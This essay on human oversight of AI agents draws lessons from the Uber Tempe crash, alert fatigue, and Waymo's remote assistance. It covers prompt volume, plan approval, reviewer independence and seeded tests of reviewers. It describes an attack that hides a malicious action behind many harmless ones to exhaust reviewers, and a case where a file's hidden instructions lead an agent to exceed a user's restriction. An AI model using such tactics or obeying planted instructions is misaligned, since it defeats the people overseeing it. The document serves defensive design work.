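Analysts in security operations centres, who sort through automatic warnings of possible cyberattacks, face a similar problem. Turan cites a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues of alert fatigue in these centres, and treats it as well established that attackers can hide an intrusion by producing enough alerts to exhaust the analysts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues of workload and repeated alerts in software that advises clinicians, and use it to suggest tracking whether an agent's reviewers disagree less often as they tire.

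Turan simulated an attack that hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones, against an agent's reviewer with a capacity of 25. If the policy escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attack fails until the attacker sends about 100 harmless actions. These results come from the same assumed fatigue curve, so they are not independent evidence that agents' reviewers tire. But they show that the number of prompts can be a security weakness, since someone other than the designer may be able to increase it.

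A sudden rise in prompts should therefore be a reason to pause the agent. Claude Code instead returns to manual approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This brings in a person when something may be wrong, but it also gives that person more prompts at that moment. Where mistakes would be serious, it seems safer to stop the session until someone has investigated.

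### Approving a plan or each step

Asking a person to approve a whole plan also reduces the number of prompts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single permission requests, so they evidently use plans to correct the agent, and they can do this before any work begins. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task at the start as well as asking for approval of individual actions.

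The agent may then depart from the plan, either because it meets an obstacle and chooses a harmful way round it or because it reads a file containing hidden instructions. In the auditor example from Hossain and colleagues, a plan to "send the auditor summary totals" would have been acceptable, because the trouble began only when the agent read the supplier's note. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

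Plan approval is safer if software then checks each action against what the person approved. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from and compares every consequential action with the user's original restriction. They tested it with two small AI models on tasks containing an attack. Unauthorised effects occurred in 110 of 240 runs without the monitor and in 13 with it. The number of harmless tasks completed fell from 214 to 206 of 240.

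The monitor returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. In the test it blocked these actions too, but Hossain and colleagues suggest sending them to a person and stating what is missing. This would be a good use of a prompt because the software has already settled the clear cases. The approach works only if the records are usually complete. When the researchers removed some records, blocking the unknown cases reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. Sending those cases to a person instead would have produced many more prompts.

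For reversible work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. The reviewer can then judge related changes in context and undo them if necessary. This approach doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

### What a prompt should show

A plan states its purpose, whereas many of the prompts criticised in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* show only a command. A reviewer needs to see:

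- the user's original restriction, in the user's own words;
- the exact action, including the file and the recipient;
- the effect, in a single statement that takes earlier steps into account;
- anything that nobody will be able to undo;
- the evidence for these statements, with any gaps marked.

The prompt for an email to the auditor might read: "This will email report.csv to the auditor. The file contains raw invoice rows. You asked for summary totals only. You cannot recall the email." The reviewer still has to decide whether to send it, but no longer has to work out what is in the file.

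Most of the list comes from Hossain and colleagues, who add that the details should come from the system's records and never from the agent's own description. If the action changes after approval, the software should check it again. The item on undoing follows from the sorting procedure. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Anthropic already shows its classifier which changes are at risk, and a human reviewer needs the same information.

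In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with the simplest screen, 77% with a full log and 82% with a statement of the action's effect. They also judged the statement faster than the log, in a median of 33 seconds rather than 39. But the statement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People then approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen, perhaps because a single sentence left out too much.

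A clear statement can also mislead if it is wrong. In a separate test, the monitor missed 7 of 120 violations and could not judge another 6. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers notice a mistaken statement, so the link to the evidence matters even if people rarely open it.

A person has time for good prompts only if the actions are sorted first. At 33 seconds each, 30 prompts take about 17 minutes a day, whereas 300 would take two and three-quarter hours.

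### Making people decide before they see the answer

A prompt presents a decision the agent has already made, and people tend to move towards an answer they have seen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate alone and a second with an AI's suggestion. The suggestion influenced the second estimate whether it improved that estimate or made it worse. Under time pressure, the suggestion's weight in the second estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

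Some designers therefore make people think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice immediately. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make a choice first, which they could then revise.

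When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, 64% of people who saw its advice immediately followed it, compared with 48% of those who faced one of the obstacles. The obstacles raised the share who chose correctly from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all the questions, the obstacles made no difference to performance, and people rated the system as more complex when it included them. These results pool the three obstacles, which did not differ reliably from one another, so the improvement cannot be attributed specifically to deciding before seeing the advice.

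*Who Goes First?* (2022) isolates the effect of deciding before seeing an AI's findings. Of 19 veterinary radiologists who each examined 40 X-rays, 11 saw the AI's findings at once and 8 recorded a diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a problem, those who saw its findings at once reported that problem 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy was almost the same. Those who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's findings.

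Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the experiment found no sign that deciding first slowed people down, although with so few people it could easily have missed a difference. The evidence that deciding first annoyed people was clearer. When asked whether the AI made them faster, those who decided first gave it an average of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

A question about the agent's plan may be less irritating. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, but these worked less well, so a designer who relied on user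 ratings would have chosen the less effective kind. Asking both kinds together may have been useless or even harmful.

These methods do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of the methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on how people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of these experiments tested the approval of an agent's commands, where errors are far rarer than one in four. A reviewer who has to justify their decisions on 30 mostly harmless prompts a day may soon type anything that will dismiss them.

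It seems sensible to reserve this kind of question for a few permanent actions, and to ask one whose answer the agent's proposal could contradict. For example, before showing the user the agent's email to the auditor, the software could ask which data the auditor is allowed to receive. The user would then find it hard to overlook a mismatch between that answer and the attached file.

### When asking about everything is right

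A rule for sorting actions may let the one catastrophic action run. Turan's results partly support asking every time. In a separate calculation that ignored fatigue, Turan treated letting one of the worst actions run as 50 times as bad as a needless prompt. Under that weighting, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. A prompt is then worthwhile if the action has more than a 1 in 50 chance of being one of the worst, and the software could not rule that out for most of these difficult actions.

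The same reasoning applies to the invented company. Let b be the chance that an action is harmful, H the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss if the harm occurs and k the cost of the prompt. Considered alone, a prompt is worthwhile if:

- b × H × L > k

Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds of work. For an unsorted action early in the day, with b at 0.001 and H at 17%, the prompt is worthwhile if the harm would set work back by more than about 16 hours. After 50 prompts, when H is 5%, the threshold rises to about 56 hours. Losing a company's main database would set work back by far more than that, so every prompt seems worthwhile.

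This argument overlooks that each added prompt makes a person less likely to catch harm in the others. In the example, a person asked about all 300 actions catches about 5 harmful ones a year, while a person asked about only 30 catches about 11. The extra six matter even more if each one is a catastrophe. At high volume, severe harm is therefore a reason to ask about fewer, carefully chosen actions and to rely on automatic safeguards for the rest.

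The case for asking about every action is much stronger at low volume. If the agent took 50 actions a day, asking about all of them would catch 17% of the harmful ones, while sorting that still asked about 90% of those would catch 15.3%. Under the example's assumptions, sorting does better above about 58 actions a day. Yan's results also support asking about everything at low volume, since people who answered all 18 prompts blocked more overreach than those who wrote their own rules.

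An agent that proposes five changes a week to a hospital's drug-dosing rules should therefore ask for approval of every one. A reviewer has time to read them all, and the hospital does not have to trust a rule for choosing which changes need review that nobody has tested on rare disasters. But even a reviewer with few prompts can miss a great deal, as Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers did. If a single wrong dose could kill someone, the hospital also needs a limit that the agent cannot exceed even with approval.

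## Staffing the human backup

When the Tempe operator began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and stayed ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. The operator first trained for the passenger-seat job. Uber merged the two jobs that September and October, and on October 25, less than five months before the crash, she began training to work alone.

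### From two operators to one

Uber told the NTSB that it switched to one operator per car because this let it run more cars and because a new dashboard tablet had made note-taking simple enough for the driver to do as well. The investigators agreed that the tablet simplified note-taking. But drivers had not had to take notes before, and even a simple entry meant looking away from the road.

The NTSB also said that a second operator might have spotted a hazard and acted on it, and might have reminded the driver of their responsibilities. How much a second operator would have helped with spotting hazards is uncertain, because the note-taker spent part of the time looking at a laptop. The reminder probably mattered more in Tempe, because streaming a television show for a whole trip would have been much harder with a colleague in the next seat.

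Uber also relied on witnesses to enforce its phone rule. It encouraged operators to report one another, and its managers usually checked the in-car video only after someone reported a possible violation. Once operators worked alone, nobody else was in the car to report a violation.

The evidence against Uber's October change to lone operators is still circumstantial. Uber's count of 18 operators caught using phones covers months before and after the change. Comparing violations per hour of driving in the two periods would have helped to show whether working alone made phone use more common, although lone operators were also less likely to be caught.

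Uber returned to two people per car when it resumed road tests in December 2018, and gave them separate duties. The driver's only duties were to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The passenger recorded events on the tablet and also monitored the road and the computer. Uber trained them to communicate with each other and added a camera that detected when the driver looked away. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera began to address the failures of oversight that had contributed to the crash.

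### Whether a second person helps

Experiments give less support for working in pairs than common sense would suggest. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce. They were also as likely to follow the aid's instructions when other information contradicted them.

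Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Forty-eight pairs of students and 48 students working alone completed four simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target while responding to gauges and a map. The aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other work.

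On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss about 10% of them, or 0.6 of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect a drop from 1.85 to 0.6, but too small to reliably detect a smaller improvement, such as a quarter fewer misses.

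The partner may have added little because both students had the same aid. In another experiment in the report, people without any aid missed 3% of comparable events, while those with the aid missed more than a third. The aid seems to have made people less likely to look at the gauges, and it could affect both members of a pair in the same way.

People may also rely on each other. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Other studies in the same review found that the presence of others improves performance, especially on simple or familiar tasks. Both results fit one theory, that other people strengthen whatever behaviour the situation already encourages. If so, a partner would help most at a company where operators normally watch the road, and could make things worse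 where they don't.

Breast-screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram, with a further reader or a panel to settle disagreements. When each radiologist has to record an opinion on every image, neither can leave the work to the other. This arrangement is closer to two people reviewing an agent's finished work than to two people watching a road. But both radiologists see the same image, so a tumour that is hard for one to see may be hard for the other, and two people reviewing an agent's work may likewise miss the same error. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments on rare targets, adding a second searcher did not solve the problem of missed targets.

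### Making two checks more independent

A second reviewer is useful only for the mistakes that the first one misses, so a company should give the two reviewers different things to check. When the agent asks to email report.csv to an auditor, one reviewer could compare the request with the user's instructions while the other opens the file and checks where its contents came from. The second reviewer would find the raw invoice rows even if the first had no reason to suspect them.

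Each reviewer should also record a decision before seeing the other's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same precaution when a person reviews an agent's proposal, and add that it leaves a record for later audits. *Who Goes First?* shows, in a study of veterinary radiologists, that deciding first can make people more independent without making them more accurate. Reviewers still need the knowledge to judge the action, and someone has to decide what happens when they disagree. It seems safest to hold a permanent action until they have resolved the disagreement.

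Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work goes ahead, and remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Uber's incentives were at best neutral toward careful checking. According to the NTSB, the operator's award for the last quarter of 2017 was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. An operator could score well on all three without watching the road closely.

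By these standards, Uber's later crews were only partly independent. The two crew members had different duties, but they looked through the same windscreen, and the passenger still had to use a tablet. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber left on after the crash, was a more independent check because it had its own sensors. A second person is also expensive, so a company using AI agents should probably reserve paired review for the few irreversible actions that an automatic safeguard cannot cover.

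### Breaks and shift limits

Before the crash, Uber let its operators drive for up to ten hours. They had to take a 20- to 40-minute break after at most four and a half hours of continuous driving, and Uber recommended a 20-minute break every two and a half hours. After the crash, Uber limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two hours.

Neither set of rules would have required the Tempe operator to stop before the crash. She had been driving for about 45 minutes, 39 of them on public roads. Her longest glance away from the road came only about 15 minutes into those 39. A break after two hours may prevent exhaustion late in a shift, but it comes too late to stop a lapse like hers.

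Because attention can fade within minutes, a schedule to prevent the vigilance decrement would have to give people a break from monitoring several times an hour. Two people in a car could do this by swapping places whenever they stopped, although each would then spend half the shift taking notes. But frequent breaks would not have stopped someone who set up a television show before leaving the garage.

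For people who review an agent's permission prompts, a limit on the number of prompts may make more sense than a limit on hours. In the earlier example of an agent that takes 300 actions a day, the reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, or 7% overall. If a break after every 50 prompts fully restored the reviewer's attention, the overall rate would rise to 17%. Under the example's assumptions, breaks could not raise it further, so at least 83% of the harmful actions would still go ahead.

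Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, task rotation, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. They present these as ways to apply earlier research to agents but do not test them. The measures are cheap enough to be worth trying, but a company should not count a break schedule as a safeguard until it has measured what its reviewers catch before and after a break.

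### Giving the work back to people

A company can also break up the monitoring by having people do the work themselves. An operator cannot watch a show while steering, and a reviewer who writes a database command has to think about what it will delete. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people alternate between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep the expertise to judge it.

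Taking control at intervals might help people stay attentive by giving them something to do when they are underloaded and reminding them that the computer will not always be in charge. The flight-simulator experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh support this only indirectly. People caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied, but they did not take over the automated task.

The Tempe trip gives one reason to doubt that spells of manual driving keep an operator attentive. The operator drove the car herself for a short time about 19 minutes before the crash, but she went back to looking at the console before it happened. However, a single brief spell is a poor test of a planned programme of manual driving.

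Keeping up a skill requires a different schedule from keeping someone alert. A few minutes of manual work every half-hour might wake a reviewer up without teaching them anything. Skills fade over weeks or months, and keeping them up takes harder practice. For example, a developer who approves an agent's database changes could plan and run one without help each month, on a copy of the data, and recover from a deliberate mistake. Routine changes would be less useful practice because the agent seldom needs help with them. A company that doesn't count the time spent practicing will overestimate what the agent saves.

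### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how much supervision one person can provide. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one user can operate at the same time. The estimate depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person takes to bring it back up. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. For AI agents, the formula is:

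- fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ attention time per visit) + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of its reviewer's attention. The fan-out, or the number of agents one reviewer can handle, is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. While the first agent works alone, the reviewer has time to help five others before the first needs help again.

This schedule keeps the reviewer busy every minute of the day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent in the example takes up 2 minutes in every 12, so four agents keep the reviewer busy 67% of the time and five keep them busy 83% of the time. On that basis, the reviewer should have at most four agents.

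The simple formula also assumes that no agent ever has to wait. If each of the six agents needs attention a sixth of the time, at random moments, then two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. An agent also waits when its reviewer has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

- fan-out = (time alone ÷ (attention time + waiting time)) + 1

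With an average wait of 2 minutes, the example gives 10 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.5, so the reviewer can supervise three agents instead of six.

Cummings and Mitchell studied this in a simulation where one person supervised four highly automated military drones. The drones followed planned routes, while the person dealt with unexpected events and gave the orders to arm and fire. Including the time drones spent waiting for a person reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, mostly because people had not noticed that a drone needed them. Even when the automation did nearly everything and people handled only exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Applied to a fan-out of six agents per person, these reductions would leave two or just under four. The figure for AI agents could be quite different, because reading code is not much like directing drones.

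A reviewer can also misjudge how long an agent can safely work alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish between how long a robot can manage without help and how long its supervisor thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can handle, and that the error grows as the supervisor's estimate gets further from the robot's actual limit. If an agent can safely work alone for 10 minutes, a reviewer who checks it every 4 minutes wastes attention that other agents need, and one who leaves it for 20 may find that it has spent the last 10 doing damage.

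Waits are longer when agents fail at the same time than when they fail at random. If a faulty update stops all six agents at once and each needs 2 minutes, the last one waits 10 minutes before the reviewer starts on it. Agents that share a model, a tool or a set of instructions are likely to fail together, but the formula assumes they fail independently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene as one way multi-agent systems can fail. A company should therefore also calculate the longest wait in a shared failure and check that the agents can safely wait that long.

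Fan-out is useful for agents that get stuck or slowly drift from the task, but it is of very little use for sudden harm. An agent that usually works well for ten minutes can still delete a database in the first nine seconds, and adding reviewers would not make up for a missing limit on deletions.

### Watching all the time or waiting for a call

Robotaxi companies have largely replaced the person who constantly watches the car with one whom the car can call. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor its cars. They answer specific questions from a car, which can then accept or reject the advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of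 the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

| | Constant watcher (Uber in Tempe) | Person on call (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per person | 1 | About 43 |
| What prompts the person to act | What they notice on the road | A question from the car |
| Hazards the computer has not recognised | The person can catch them if attentive | The person is unlikely to hear of them in time |
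| Typical weakness | Attention fades while nothing happens | The person has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly |

Under the simple fan-out formula, one person can support 43 cars only if each car drives alone for at least 42 times as long as a request takes. If a request takes one minute, each car must drive alone for at least 42 minutes between requests. The real requirement may be easier to meet, because some of the 3,000 cars will be parked at any moment. But outsiders cannot check whether it is met. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their assistants step in.

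A person on call does not spend hours watching an empty road and knows from each question what to look at, but can still answer wrongly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one such error in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding, though nobody was hurt.

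The car had safely stopped before any other vehicle did, but the assistant's wrong answer then led it to break the law. The NTSB has not yet established why the assistant was wrong. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence or was looking at out-of-date images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff, and the delay for its US centres is typically 0.15 seconds each way. Four other vehicles drove past the bus before the assistant answered, which may have made the signals look inactive.

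All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case shows why this is a weak safeguard when a car needs to ask a question. A car that asks whether the signals are active is uncertain about them, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. An agent that asks its user whether a set of records is safe to delete has the same problem. The software can ask for evidence with the answer or send the question to a second person, but it cannot rely on the agent to recognise a mistaken "yes".

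People on call also face sudden surges in demand. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a San Francisco blackout in which hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles. If 350 cars needed help from 70 assistants at once, and each request took a minute, the last cars would wait four minutes before an assistant got to them. Though tolerable for a parked car, that delay is serious when the car is blocking an ambulance.

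### When the system does not know it needs help

Remote assistance would almost certainly not have saved Elaine Herzberg. Uber's software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so nothing would have prompted it to request help earlier. Even if it had requested help at that moment, a delay of 0.15 seconds each way would have left a remote assistant 0.9 seconds to look at the scene, decide and reply. An attentive person in the car could have seen her well before the software detected the emergency.

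The same gap exists in current robotaxis. Texas officials counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses before the company's recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). If a car confidently but wrongly concludes that a bus has no active signals, it will drive on without asking a human for help. In another case, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. The car braked by itself, and the NTSB account first mentions the remote assistant after the collision, when the assistant called the emergency services.

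Waymo's arrangement depends on the car handling urgent hazards without help and recognising most of the situations it doesn't understand. Uber's test car could do neither reliably, which is why it needed someone watching constantly. A company that moves its reviewers from watching agents to answering their questions relies on its agents in the same way. It should have evidence that the agents ask when they should, not only that they ask less often.

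Part of the solution is for something other than the agent to decide when to call a person. Fixed rules can send every deletion of customer data to a person, however confident the agent is, and a separate monitor can call someone when an action conflicts with the user's instructions. These calls add to the reviewer's queue, so a company has to count them when it decides how many agents one person can support.

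The agent also needs a safe way to wait when nobody answers. Several robotaxi companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. Waiting is easier for most agents, which can stop before the next action. But some work is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a live database to a new server. The agent should not begin that kind of job until a person is free to supervise it from start to finish.

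## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

Uber's test cars had cameras facing the operators, so the company could have checked whether they were watching the road. The NTSB concluded that regularly reviewing the recordings could have revealed phone use, shown whether operators kept their hands above the wheel, and helped supervisors coach those whose attention was slipping. Uber described its video checks as random, but managers made few of them, usually after a report.

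These checks caught 18 operators using phones, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so it is hard to tell from this total how common phone use was. It was probably rare if managers watched 2,000 recordings to find the 18, but probably common if they watched 40, even though most checks were prompted by reports and so were more likely to find violations.

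Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash, and no colleague had reported her.

### What random checks could have found

Random checks don't depend on a report, and a company needs surprisingly few of them to find a repeated violation. If an operator breaks the rule on a share p of shifts, and a manager checks n shifts chosen at random, then:

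- chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an operator watches television on one shift in ten, a manager who checks one shift a week has an 88% chance of finding out within 20 weeks, about the time between the start of the Tempe operator's solo training and the crash. Nobody knows how often she streamed shows at work, so we can't conclude from this calculation that Uber would have caught her.

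Each check could also have been short. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Ten still images from random moments of that driving time would have had a 98% chance of including at least one such glance, and would have included three or four on average. One downward glance could be innocent, but several in ten images would justify watching the whole recording.

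After the crash, outside reviewers hired by Uber recommended periodic, unannounced checks on operators. Uber also had a new camera system that monitored operators' attention during the drive. If an operator looked away from the road for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided what to do. Uber described the system as a coaching tool.

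If "several seconds" meant three seconds, the chime would have sounded during seven of the Tempe operator's 23 glances in the last three minutes. It would also have sounded early in her 26.5-second glance, more than 23 minutes before the crash. A supervisor who read the report of that glance immediately would have had time to call her back. The NTSB gave no figures on how well the cameras worked in practice.

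### What driver monitoring achieves in ordinary cars

Better evidence comes from ordinary cars with partial automation, whose drivers must keep watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, studied 14 people who had never used such a system and who drove a Tesla for a month. When the car did not detect their hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder. If they ignored it, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of the system for the rest of the trip.

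IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Drivers responded to the first reminder within about three seconds on average. Between the first and fourth weeks, they learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. The rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, which could be mistaken for growing attentiveness, but the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, and drivers spent more of the time around each alert looking away, doing something else or keeping both hands off the wheel.

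The sample was small, and Tesla's system at the time sensed only force on the steering wheel. An eye-tracking camera should be harder to get around, but drivers can still do it. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which Fords with such cameras hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. The timer for Ford's distraction alert reset whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road. In one crash, the driver had repeatedly looked at the car's central screen and only glanced ahead. The system also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held in the same line of sight, and the other driver had probably been using a phone. That driver was also impaired and speeding, so better monitoring might not have prevented that crash.

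Ford's driver monitoring was better than most. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of 14 systems met all of IIHS's driver-monitoring requirements, but Ford's came very close. Drivers respond to alerts, so the evidence supports using them, but a company should not treat fewer serious warnings as proof that people are paying attention. Sending the video to a supervisor, as Uber did, is a sensible addition because a person can see when a driver is only nudging the wheel or glancing up to stop the chime.

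### Careful-looking reviews that miss the error

A camera can show that a driver failed to see a pedestrian because the driver was looking down. It is much less useful for monitoring someone who reviews an agent's work, because a reviewer can look straight at faulty code and still think it is correct.

*Looks Fine to Me* measures how often people miss a coding agent's errors. In the study, 36 people each worked on six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent produced correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed its automatic checks in two, and code with a silent defect in the other two. A silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing.

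Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have identified the reviews that missed defects.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to review its own code. But they tested something relevant to the task's requirements in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the mistake,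 but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The recordings did little to distinguish good reviews from bad ones. On average, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the difference was reversed. Heart and breathing measurements did not reliably differ between fixed and missed defects.

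Time spent was a much better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defects they found, so forcing reviewers to spend longer would not necessarily double their catches. Reviewers who know that the company tracks response times can also leave a prompt open for a minute before approving it, much as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

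### How quickly renewed attention fades

The same experiment suggests that reviewers may need frequent reminders that the agent can be wrong. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task in between.

The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The 11 cases came from six people, and the 95% confidence intervals run from about 31% to 69% for the first figure and from 2% to 38% for the second. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with people fixing 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another. The gap between the two figures remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Overall, people did no better on silent defects after seeing a visible failure than before it. If the effect is real, an annual exercise would do very little to keep reviewers alert.

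The effect of feedback may last longer. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw which of their first three solutions had been wrong. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often when they did check. Practice could explain some or all of the improvement, because the experiment had no comparison group that continued without feedback.

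### How airports test their screeners

Giving reviewers known errors directly tests whether they catch them. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener must report the weapon, then learns whether they were right. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the method also makes threats appear more often, which should make screeners more willing to report them.

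Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their catch rate falls below a minimum. At the airport that Riz à Porta and his co-authors studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies found rates of roughly 80% to 90%.

These rates are much higher than those in many laboratory searches for rare targets, but they do not prove that the projected images make screeners better. They were not compared with rates at similar airports that don't use the images, and they cover only fake threats. The evidence that the method is useful for measuring screeners' performance is stronger, because it gives an airport thousands of cases with known answers that it could not get from real weapons.

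Clinical laboratories are tested in a similar way. Along with real patients' samples, they must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they do not. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites these precedents in proposing that AI companies plant flaws in their agents' work and report the share that gets past both automatic monitors and human reviewers. According to the paper, no company has yet run such a test on the human reviewers behind its monitors, or at least has not published one. Anthropic ran a one-off test of this kind on 1,053 people, but they were paid testers hired for the purpose. Apollo Research, which made the proposal, already runs similar tests on AI companies' automatic monitors, so it has some interest in seeing them spread.

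### Running a seeded test

A company should start with the harms it expects its reviewers to catch, drawing on its own incidents and near misses. A test full of obviously destructive commands doesn't measure whether reviewers notice subtler mistakes. Salerno and colleagues found that agents often do more than the user asked while staying within their permissions, so some cases should involve an allowed action that exceeds the task. Others should contain mistakes that pass every automatic check, because Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume code is correct if it passes.

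In the earlier auditor example, a seeded test could show the reviewer a prompt to email the file of raw invoice rows. The prompt must include everything a careful reviewer would need to notice the problem, or the test will measure the quality of the prompt instead of the reviewer's attention. Where the correct answer is disputable, Reid and colleagues suggest first having people judge the case with plenty of time, then comparing their answer with what reviewers decide under a normal workload.

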